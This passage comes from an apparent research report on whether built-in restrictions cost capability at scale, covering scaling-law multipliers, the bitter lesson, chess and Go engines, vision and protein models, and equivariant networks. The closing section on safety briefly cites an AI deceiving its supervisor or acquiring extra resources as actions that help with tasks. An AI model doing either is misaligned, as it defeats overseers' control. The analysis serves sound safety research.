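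The effect depends heavily on how much the floor rises. Adding 0.2 to the corrected value of $E$ gives 2.02, so a language model with that floor would predict text worse than Chinchilla did in 2022, even with unlimited size and data. If the floor rises by only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.2 at $C_0$ and 2.3 at a million times $C_0$, and the restricted system can match the general one until the general one's compute reaches about $10^{17}$ times $C_0$. At any amount of compute a developer is likely to have, that restriction requires much less extra compute than a constant multiplier of 9.

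A simple model shows what determines which pattern occurs. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) treats the function to be learned as a list of independent components, which the system learns one at a time. The loss is the total weight of the components it hasn't yet learned. If the $j$th largest component has a weight proportional to $j^{-1.1}$, a system that has learned the first $n$ has a remaining loss roughly proportional to $n^{-0.1}$. A restriction that wastes every second step doubles the number of steps needed to reach any given loss. If the system learns only the first $n^{0.8}$ components in $n$ steps, the size of the exponent falls from 0.1 to 0.08. If the system can never learn a particular component, the lowest achievable loss rises by that component's weight.

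On this account, a restriction raises the floor only if no larger model can get around it. The account simplifies real networks, whose learned components can interfere with one another, but developers can still use it before training to check whether a larger model could get around a restriction.

### Measuring the multiplier

Researchers measure the multiplier by comparing a restricted system with the loss curve of an unrestricted baseline. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) train models of increasing size for each design. They estimate the computing power a design needs to reach a given loss by drawing a straight line between its two nearest measured points, with both loss and computing power on logarithmic scales. Suppose the baseline reaches a loss of 3.0 with $10^{19}$ operations and 2.8 with $10^{20}$,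 while a restricted model reaches 2.9 with $10^{20}$. The line puts the baseline at 2.9 after about $3.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so the multiplier is about 3.2.

The method also works for a single subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data to reduce models' medical ability. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This factor grew with scale, which they interpret as a lower scaling exponent on medical text.

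Interpolation gives the multiplier only at budgets where somebody has trained both systems. A forecast for larger budgets depends on which of the three patterns applies, and small experiments may not reveal that. In the example with the floor raised by 0.2, tests at $C_0$ and $10\,C_0$ would give multipliers of 9 and 18. An analyst might conclude that the multiplier roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in budget, as it would with a lower exponent, and predict about 500 at a million times $C_0$, where the true figure is 8 million. With the floor raised by 0.02, the same tests would give 1.22 and 1.29, which an analyst could mistake for a constant. Developers of weight-sparse language models estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, but that range alone doesn't show whether the multiplier would grow with the budget.

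Fitting errors make the patterns harder to separate. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving the floor out of the formula can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Even with the floor included, the two fits to the Chinchilla data give floors that differ by 0.12. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature in their results, so projections from the smallest models differed from those based on larger ones. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in a popular shortcut that fits a parabola to the losses at each budget.

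Comparing the fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for two designs is risky too. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) points out that a parameter means something different in a network that reuses its weights, and recommends comparing the lowest loss each design reaches at each budget.

Tuning can also affect the exponent. Chen and colleagues found a small design change that improved it, but the improvement disappeared when they trained the new design with settings chosen for the old one. A restricted system could therefore look worse than it is if it is trained with settings chosen for the system it is compared with.

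### What experiments on network design have found

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten network designs at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design changed with scale. Several matched or beat the standard Transformer when small and then fell behind. Going from the "base" to the "large" size improved the standard Transformer's prediction score by 8.4%, but improved that of Performer, a design that uses less computation to relate distant words, by only 2.7%. These results gave an early reason to doubt the view, held by many researchers, that a network's design changes only the constant in its scaling law.

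ALBERT, which forces all its layers to share one set of weights, did worst. As its size increased, its training loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 77 to 27. A multiplier based on loss alone would not reflect this drop. But Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger ones did not get the extra data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

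Chen and colleagues isolated the cost of weight sharing more carefully. They compared networks that apply one block of layers twice with networks that have separate weights for each pass. Both kinds perform the same number of operations per token, but sharing removes every function that needs different weights in the two passes. They tuned the settings and the ratio of data to size separately for each kind. The cost of sharing was a factor of 1.08 at $10^{18}$ operations and 1.06 at $10^{20}$, so the multiplier was nearly constant.

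When they instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, sharing became an advantage. A model with more passes through the shared block needed 2.2 times less computing power to match the best loss of a conventional model. This agrees with what learning theory predicts for small datasets.

Larger differences in design can change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what came before. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as Transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Removing the main improvements to Transformers since 2017 left the exponent almost unchanged. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues say that better tuning might narrow the gap. A restriction can even raise the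 exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found this in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* when they built rotational symmetry into networks that predict forces between atoms.

These studies provide better evidence that a multiplier grows than of why it grows. Gundlach and colleagues subtract the same floor, 1.9, from the losses of both designs, and Chen and colleagues use the standard Transformer's floor for all of theirs. A design with a higher floor would therefore appear in their fits to have a lower exponent. This hardly matters for weight sharing, because the measured multiplier did not grow. It matters more for the LSTM, where Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a lower exponent to 2023 budgets and estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. If a higher floor for the LSTM explains part of the measured gap, the true gain at those budgets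 is probably larger.

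## Where did hand-built structure lose to general learning?

Many AI systems once contained a lot of human knowledge about their task, such as which chess positions are good or how a protein's atoms fit together. Developers later removed much of it and let the systems learn from data instead. These cases involve much larger budgets than most laboratory comparisons of network designs, and they are the main reason many researchers expect any built-in restriction to eventually lose to general learning.

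### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The argument depends on the premise that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. A typical research project is too short for this to matter much, so researchers act as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, however, far more computing power becomes available to any method that can use it. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that can use almost any amount.

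Sutton observes from this history that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps in the short term. In the long run, he argues, the gains level off and the approach even holds back progress, and the breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that used less knowledge of speech and much more computation.

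Sutton accepts that hand-built knowledge and general learning could in principle be combined. But he argues that in practice, researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

The essay doesn't say whether a knowledge-based system faces a constant compute multiplier, a lower exponent or a raised floor, although its word "plateaus" suggests a raised floor. It also treats all built-in knowledge alike, though some is a hard restriction and some is an extra input or a starting point for training, which the data can override.

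### Chess and Go

A traditional chess program searches ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. His essay presents the win as a victory for search over human understanding, but Michael Nielsen argues in a critique that Deep Blue used a lot of both. It examined about 200 million positions per second and scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. One feature gave a rook partial credit for being on a file (a column of the board) blocked by a pawn that might soon leave the file by capturing. According to Deep Blue's developers, that feature was critical in the second game of the match.

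Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how such scoring works in Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Experts write features $\phi_i(s)$ of a position $s$, such as material, trapped pieces and king safety. Each gets a weight $w_i$, which developers tune by hand and automatically, and the score is the sum

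$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

This is a hard restriction, because no choice of weights can express a pattern that the features leave out. Suppose an exposed king lowers the value of its owner's position by one pawn if the opponent still has a queen, and otherwise makes no difference. A formula that adds a constant, a weight for "exposed king" and a weight for "enemy queen" can't represent this. If the four combinations are equally common, the weights that minimize mean squared error are off by a quarter of a pawn in each. A programmer who thinks of the combination can fix this by adding a feature for it.

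The first big break with human knowledge came in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had trained partly on games between human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

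After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Human games and hand-made features? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
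| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the result to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The table supports a more modest version of this claim. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games and features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, while AlphaGo Zero, without the human knowledge, was only 327 points above Master. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. People designed these improvements too, but neither relied on knowledge about Go.

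Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both networks had the same hypothesis class. The imitator's training goal held it back, since a perfect imitator of human players also makes their mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero removed one hard restriction on the policy class. Earlier Go programs excluded moves that filled in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. These moves are legal but nearly always blunders, and AlphaGo Zero could play them. Silver and colleagues didn't measure how removing this restriction affected playing strength.

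The program kept the rules of the game, a network shaped like the board, the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original, and tree search. Without search, its rating fell by 2,130 points, to slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. Search was still a structure that people chose and built in, though Sutton would count it as a general method.

In December 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It no longer used the board's rotational and reflective symmetries, which chess lacks, and still won 60 of 100 games of Go against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 specialised chips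 were generating its practice games, for a total of about 20,000 chip-hours.

That match compared two whole systems with different search methods and hardware. A change within Stockfish provides a better test of the evaluation alone. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, that could score positions in place of the hand-written formula, and they kept the search the same. Earlier networks had been too slow for this kind of search. NNUE runs efficiently on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the network gained 93 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 63% of the available game points.

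The developers kept the old formula in the program for three more years, partly in the hope that it could supply useful inputs to the network, but it never did. By July 2023 the program used it only for positions that were nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* records the formula's deletion, which removed about a quarter of the code and weakened the program by around 2 Elo points. The project's wiki, quoted in the Lichess page *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, puts the old formula about 250 points behind the network. If that figure is comparable with the 93 points of 2020, the gap more than doubled while the developers improved the network and left the formula alone.

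Human chess knowledge has since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and its developers can now train on over 100 billion positions. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added new ones for pairs of pawns. Training determines how much weight these inputs get. Chess knowledge is evidently still useful to a learned evaluation, so the fixed formula's main weakness was probably that it restricted what the program could express.

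### Image recognition

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the restrictions built into convolutional networks. The model cuts the image into square patches and feeds them to a standard Transformer as if they were words. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

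Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers did better depended on the amount of training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both on 1.3 million images, the convolutional networks did better. They then trained both on random subsets of a collection of 303 million images. A small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. This reversal resembles the crossing of the two error curves in learning theory. On the full collection, the convolutional networks needed about two to four times as much computing power to match the transformers.

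The trained transformers had learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. Their position codes reflected the rows and columns of the image, and some units in the early layers attended only to nearby patches. Networks that put convolutional layers in front of a transformer did slightly better than pure transformers when trained with little compute, but the advantage disappeared in larger models.

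Later work makes the convolutional network's defeat look much less decisive. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the design and found that it competed well with leading transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argued that many earlier comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. They trained a stronger family on about 4 billion images and compared it with published transformers on ImageNet, a standard test:

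| Network | Type | Training cost (thousand core-hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

On these figures, the compute multiplier for convolution is about 1, even with billions of images. The comparison is rough because Smith and colleagues estimated how much compute the transformers would need on the type of chip they used themselves, and they had optimised the convolutional networks for that chip. The transformers had also trained on a somewhat smaller collection of images.

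Smith and colleagues nevertheless say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computing power and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is a weaker lesson than Sutton's, since restricting the design sacrifices little capability if the design hardly matters. Sutton's essay even lists convolution, a built-in restriction, among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep.

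Results on medical scans are less favourable to convolution. *nnFoundation* (2026) trained transformers and convolutional networks on three-dimensional images. Enlarging the transformer from 205 million to 674 million parameters improved it substantially, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 million to 696 million brought no consistent benefit. The project still released one of each because they had complementary strengths on local and global tasks. Convolution may limit the gains from scale on some tasks and barely reduce performance on others.

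### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts accurately. Its final stage had a lot of geometry built in. It gave each amino acid a position and orientation in space, and set the angles at which the bonds of its side chain twist. This stage was also *equivariant*, meaning that rotating the input geometry was guaranteed to rotate the output with it. During training, carefully tuned penalties discouraged chemically impossible structures.

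Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced this stage with diffusion, a general method. During training, the program adds random noise to the known coordinates of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. It learns how neighbouring atoms fit together from removing a little noise, and the overall shape from removing a lot. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. It has no built-in frames, bond angles or equivariance, and is instead trained on structures in random orientations.

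The main reason for the change was that AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, drug molecules and ions. A description in terms of amino acids suits proteins but is awkward for these. Abramson and colleagues had already found that removing most of this stage's complexity from AlphaFold 2 reduced its accuracy only modestly. The built-in geometry was therefore adding little accuracy on proteins while making the system harder to extend to anything else. AlphaFold 3 also outperformed AlphaFold 2 on proteins, but so much else had changed that the improvement can't be attributed to removing the geometry.

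Dropping the structure also meant that the diffusion network sometimes produced plausible-looking shapes for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold system to the training data, because that system represented such regions as long loose loops. The new network learned to do the same, but its design does not require it to.

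AlphaFold 3 kept another kind of built-in geometry. It has a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and updates each entry using the triangles that the pair forms with other positions. This is slow, but developers have been reluctant to give it up. *SeedFold* (2025), a project to scale up such models, identifies triangular attention as the main computational bottleneck but treats one of its components as essential for reasoning about three-dimensional shape. In October 2026, work was still under way to speed up the triangle operations for OpenFold3, a similar model (*TurboPairFormer*, 2026).

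*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed the triangle operations used in AlphaFold. Its largest model has 3 billion parameters, uses only standard Transformer blocks, and is competitive with the best specialised systems on standard tests. But only about 160,000 of its training structures came from experiments, while some 9 million were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold. A general network can evidently learn to fold proteins without built-in geometry, but this one learned largely from the output of systems that had it. Without those systems, it would have needed another source of data.

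### Driving

Self-driving software traditionally used learned networks to recognise objects and hand-written code to decide what the car should do. In early 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its driver-assistance software to customers. According to the release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Drivers still had to watch the road and take over if the network made a mistake.

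Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described in December 2025 how it had similarly let learning take over much of the driving. Its system trains as one large model, but the model also produces an explicit description of the objects and roads around the car, which the company uses partly to check planned paths for safety. Neither company's description includes a controlled comparison like Stockfish's, so these cases provide little evidence of how much the old code reduced performance or how much the remaining checks reduce it.

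### What the critics get right

Nielsen objects that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton's essay therefore gives little guidance to someone choosing a method now. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have crushed a program built like AlphaZero in 1997. This is plausible, because a hand-written formula remained Stockfish's best option until 2020, 23 years after Deep Blue's victory. A developer who abandoned hand-written evaluation in 1997 would have chosen the approach that eventually won, but would have lost to programs that kept it for two decades.

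Another objection is that the lesson depends on the kind of knowledge being built in. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network has the right symmetries built in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. The games fit this view well, since AlphaZero kept the exact rules of chess but did without rules of thumb such as the value of a trapped bishop. Proteins fit it less well. Rezende names protein folding as a success for built-in knowledge such as symmetry, but AlphaFold 3 later dropped rotational symmetry even though it holds exactly. Equivariant networks still do better on some other scientific problems. Building in exact knowledge never excludes the right answer, but a network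 with enough data may be able to learn that knowledge anyway.

Nielsen also complains that Sutton's examples all come from AI. Nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator, and better algorithms have contributed far more than faster machines to factoring large numbers. Language models now write a lot of software, but a calculator program written by one is still a set of exact rules.

### How far the lesson applies to safety

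Every structure that developers later removed had been added to improve performance, and they judged it by that standard. A safety restriction has a different purpose and could lower a system's performance while still doing exactly what its designers wanted, so this history doesn't show that such restrictions fail. It shows that developers remove a structure that lowers performance when they have no other reason to keep it. Stockfish's developers, for example, had no other reason to accept the old formula's 93-point handicap.

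The chess program's developers accepted a loss of about 2 points to remove a quarter of their code, which made the program easier to maintain. Developers will sometimes accept slightly worse performance in return for another benefit. Safety could be such a benefit, but in the chess example the loss was tiny and the developers who accepted it also received the benefit.

How well the lesson transfers also depends on what the restriction removes. The hand-written chess formula dictated how the program evaluated positions, and requiring a model to reason only in concepts people can follow would restrict it in much the same way. The formula was also readable, since anyone could look up how many points it gave for a trapped piece. Its defeat is therefore a bad sign for that kind of restriction. The 250-point gap probably overstates the loss in capability, though, because nobody spent those years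 trying to build the strongest evaluation that people could still read.

Removing virology from a language model's training data differs from building in structure because it doesn't dictate how the model drafts a contract. Sutton's argument therefore gives no particular reason to expect any loss in contract drafting to grow with scale. Still, filters meant to improve the quality of training text can become a handicap at high computing budgets, as hand-built structure can.

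AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, which is a hard restriction on its policy class. This doesn't weaken its play, however much computing power it has, because an illegal move can't help to win a game. The ban on filling one's own eyes, which also looked harmless, excluded legal moves, and a strong enough player might find a position where one of them is best. Similarly, a safety rule doesn't reduce capability if it forbids only actions that would never help with the task. But many of the actions that worry safety researchers, such as deceiving a supervisor or acquiring extra resources, are worrying partly because they would help with the task.

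## Where has hard structure held its own?

A hard restriction doesn't reduce accuracy if every function it rules out is wrong. Some restrictions drawn from physics probably meet this condition. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, so a network that predicts anything else is wrong. An equivariant network's predicted forces always rotate with the molecule. AlphaFold 3 isn't equivariant, but researchers in other parts of science have kept equivariance and measured how much it helps.

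### Two scaling studies that disagree

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard Transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, which stores geometric quantities such as directions and rotations alongside ordinary numbers. Both were tested on 400,000 simulations of rigid objects that fall and collide. Each simulation contains three to ten objects, whose surfaces are made of small triangles. The network is given the scene at two moments and predicts where every triangle's corners will be at the next.

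The equivariant network won at every training budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, with roughly half the loss. The fitted curves are

$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The 95% confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the results are consistent with the unrestricted network needing a constant multiple of the equivariant network's compute. By these formulas, the plain Transformer needs about 21 times as much compute to match an equivariant one trained with $10^{16}$ operations, and about 9 times as much at $10^{19}$. The curves would cross near $10^{27}$ operations, but the intervals are far too wide to support that forecast.

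The networks were tiny by current standards. In the fitted formulas, the best size was 250,000 to 1.9 million parameters for the plain Transformer and roughly 4,000 to 400,000 for the equivariant one. Brehmer and colleagues also counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant network used the hardware particularly inefficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice until someone writes better software for it.

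They then fixed the budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The plain Transformer fell much further behind on small datasets. Training on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the examples (data augmentation) closed that gap when each example was repeated thousands of times, but made no difference when the network saw each example only once.

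Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network to predict the energy and forces of molecules, using 34 million examples and models with up to 79 million parameters. They found that the exponent depends on the design:

| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent | Extra compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
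| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed descriptions of direction | 0.403 | 6 times |

On these figures, the unconstrained network would need about 690 times its compute budget to keep up with a tenfold increase in eSEN's. The designs ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

The table is weaker evidence for the restriction itself than it appears. EGNN and eSEN both guarantee rotational symmetry, yet their exponents are 0.173 and 0.403. Adding the guarantee in EGNN's simple form raised the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173, so most of the improvement seems to come from richer geometric features, which make useful functions easier to express. Within eSEN, describing direction in more detail also improved the exponent, although the symmetry guarantee stayed the same.

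The studies' findings on augmentation also conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their data for 100 passes and found that augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN kept growing. When they instead added a loss term that rewarded correct predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule, the exponent for compute did not change, and training took six times as much compute per example.

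The tasks differ, but the choice of networks probably matters too. Brehmer and colleagues compared two Transformers that were as alike as possible. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that differ in many ways, and left out plain Transformers because their training became unstable at larger sizes. Brehmer and colleagues' experiment is therefore a better measure of what the symmetry guarantee adds, and they found a roughly constant advantage.

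### Larger networks without the guarantee

Large unconstrained networks are not far behind eSEN, as they would be if its lead grew as fast as those exponents imply. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a network with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 out of 1 and eSEN scored 0.925. PET needed more passes through the data than published equivariant models, presumably because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry.

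On a separate collection of molecules, a smaller PET trained for three times as many passes as eSEN. Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two models used about the same total computation, because each PET pass required less. PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test groups and lower force errors on five.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed even more built-in structure. Physics-based networks usually let an atom interact directly only with others inside a fixed radius. Their plain Transformer had no such limit but learned to attend less to distant atoms. In its early layers, attention dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers usually put the cutoff. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with a physics-based network on energies and forces for the same training compute. But in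 *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), a Transformer that relied on augmentation alone got worse as it got larger, at least with a limited number of training samples.

Bigi and colleagues offer a useful way to predict which restrictions a developer can drop. They assume that the forces change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, and that atoms up to 4 ångströms away matter. To learn rotational symmetry from examples, a network then has to see about

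$$\frac{4\pi \times 4^2}{0.1^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

orientations of each arrangement. That is feasible for a large dataset, because similar arrangements already occur in many orientations. But the forces also don't depend on the order in which a computer lists the atoms. An atom with 30 neighbours has $30!$ possible orderings, or about $10^{32}$, and no dataset could cover them. Nearly all modern networks for this task, including PET, therefore still build in that symmetry. Even the "plain" Transformer in the rigid-body study ignored the order of its triangles, and both networks in that study moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved their predictions substantially.

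### Learning the structure, or only leaning towards it

Image recognition is a more surprising example of learned symmetry. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the outputs of 410 trained vision models change when an image shifts very slightly. Convolutional networks are supposed to have consistency under such shifts built in, yet vision transformers were often more consistent after training. Among models of similar accuracy, the two kinds did not differ significantly.

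A convolutional network only partly guarantees that its features shift with the image. A convolution handles whole-pixel shifts exactly, except at the edges of the image, but objects also move by fractions of a pixel. Other layers shrink the image or apply non-linear functions, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns that move by the wrong amount when the image shifts. More data, larger models and better training methods often reduced this error more than a design change meant to fix it. A restriction on one component may therefore not restrict the whole system, so a developer who relies on it for safety has to check the finished network.

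Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turned a hard restriction into a soft preference. They replaced each layer with a sum $A(x) + B(x)$, where $A$ obeys the symmetry and $B$ can compute anything an ordinary layer can. Training adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\lVert B \rVert^2}{2\sigma_b^2}.$$

In Finzi and colleagues' experiments on physical systems, $\sigma_a^2$ was 100,000 and $\sigma_b^2$ was 1, so a weight in $B$ was penalized 100,000 times as heavily as an equal one in $A$. The network therefore uses $B$ only for what $A$ can't fit. One test used a double pendulum, whose motion is symmetric until wind blows from one side. Without wind, the soft version performed about as well as the hard one. With wind, it beat both the hard version and an unstructured network. When the researchers deliberately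 built in the wrong symmetry, the hard version failed, while the soft one did as well as the unstructured network.

On CIFAR-10 images, the same soft method had an error rate of 12.6%, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for an unstructured one. Flexibility therefore added 0.6 percentage points of error where the structure was right. But the soft method predicted the motion of a simulated four-legged robot less accurately than an unstructured network did, and it made training unstable for a humanoid.

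These results support Wilson's case for soft preferences when the goal is to predict well. But a network that has learned a symmetry may not follow it on every input. Gruver and colleagues found that both convolutional networks and vision transformers became less consistent on unfamiliar images such as medical scans. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation raised an unconstrained network's task score to match the equivariant network's, but never made it exactly symmetric. When training covered only some of the rotations, making the unconstrained network larger did not close the gap in either task score or symmetry.

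Average error can hide serious failures of this kind. A molecular simulation applies the predicted forces over and over, and may reach arrangements missing from the training data. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove that a model can have minute average errors in energy and force and still trap a simulation in the wrong region for an extremely long time. Their proof adds a false valley to the energy landscape where there is almost no training data. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that any existing model fails. A hard restriction such as symmetry guarantees only the property it specifies, and Ananth and Yue construct models that obey the symmetries but still settle into the wrong distribution of arrangements. A close match between the learned and true energies everywhere is enough to guarantee the right distribution.

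### Predictions from tables of records

Many important predictions use tables in which each row is a person and each column is a fact such as age or blood pressure. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth for data like these. If the columns are meaningful, she wrote, complicated models often do no better than short lists of rules or simple scores.

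Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is her best-known example. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), using the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
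| Simple formula, seven facts | 66.6% |
| Simple formula, age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Flexible non-linear model, seven facts | 65.2% |

The two-fact formula did as well as anything else. Rudin's group found a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The comparison with the flexible model is more informative, because COMPAS might be a poor product. The flexible model did no better than the simple formula given the same seven facts.

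Rudin explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, which is all the models in a class whose loss is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. Fazelpour's point about fairness constraints relies on the same idea.

Noise makes the set larger. Suppose chance events flip the true outcome for a fraction $\rho$ of people, whatever their records say. A model that would be wrong about a fraction $R$ of people without the noise is then wrong about

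$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)R.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, a perfect model has an error rate of 30%, and a simple rule that misses 5% of the underlying pattern has an error rate of 32%. Noise has reduced a five-point advantage to two points. It also makes the better model harder to identify. In a test on 200 people, the two would disagree on ten people on average. In a sample with exactly ten disagreements, the simple rule does at least as well as the perfect model about 15% of the time.

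The argument makes it likely that a good simple model exists, but doesn't prove it. A large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Even if it contains a readable one, that model can be hard to find, as with the three-term rules. The argument also stops supporting interpretable models when the outcome depends reliably on a complicated pattern.

Opaque models have since improved. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes TabPFN, a Transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole new table as input and predicts the missing entries without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat earlier methods that had been tuned for hours, and a version released later in 2025 handled about 50,000 rows. This weakens Rudin's claim for tables with patterns that older methods missed. But TabPFN can't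 predict chance events, so there is little reason to expect a large gain on records like those from Broward County.

### Do safety restrictions meet these conditions?

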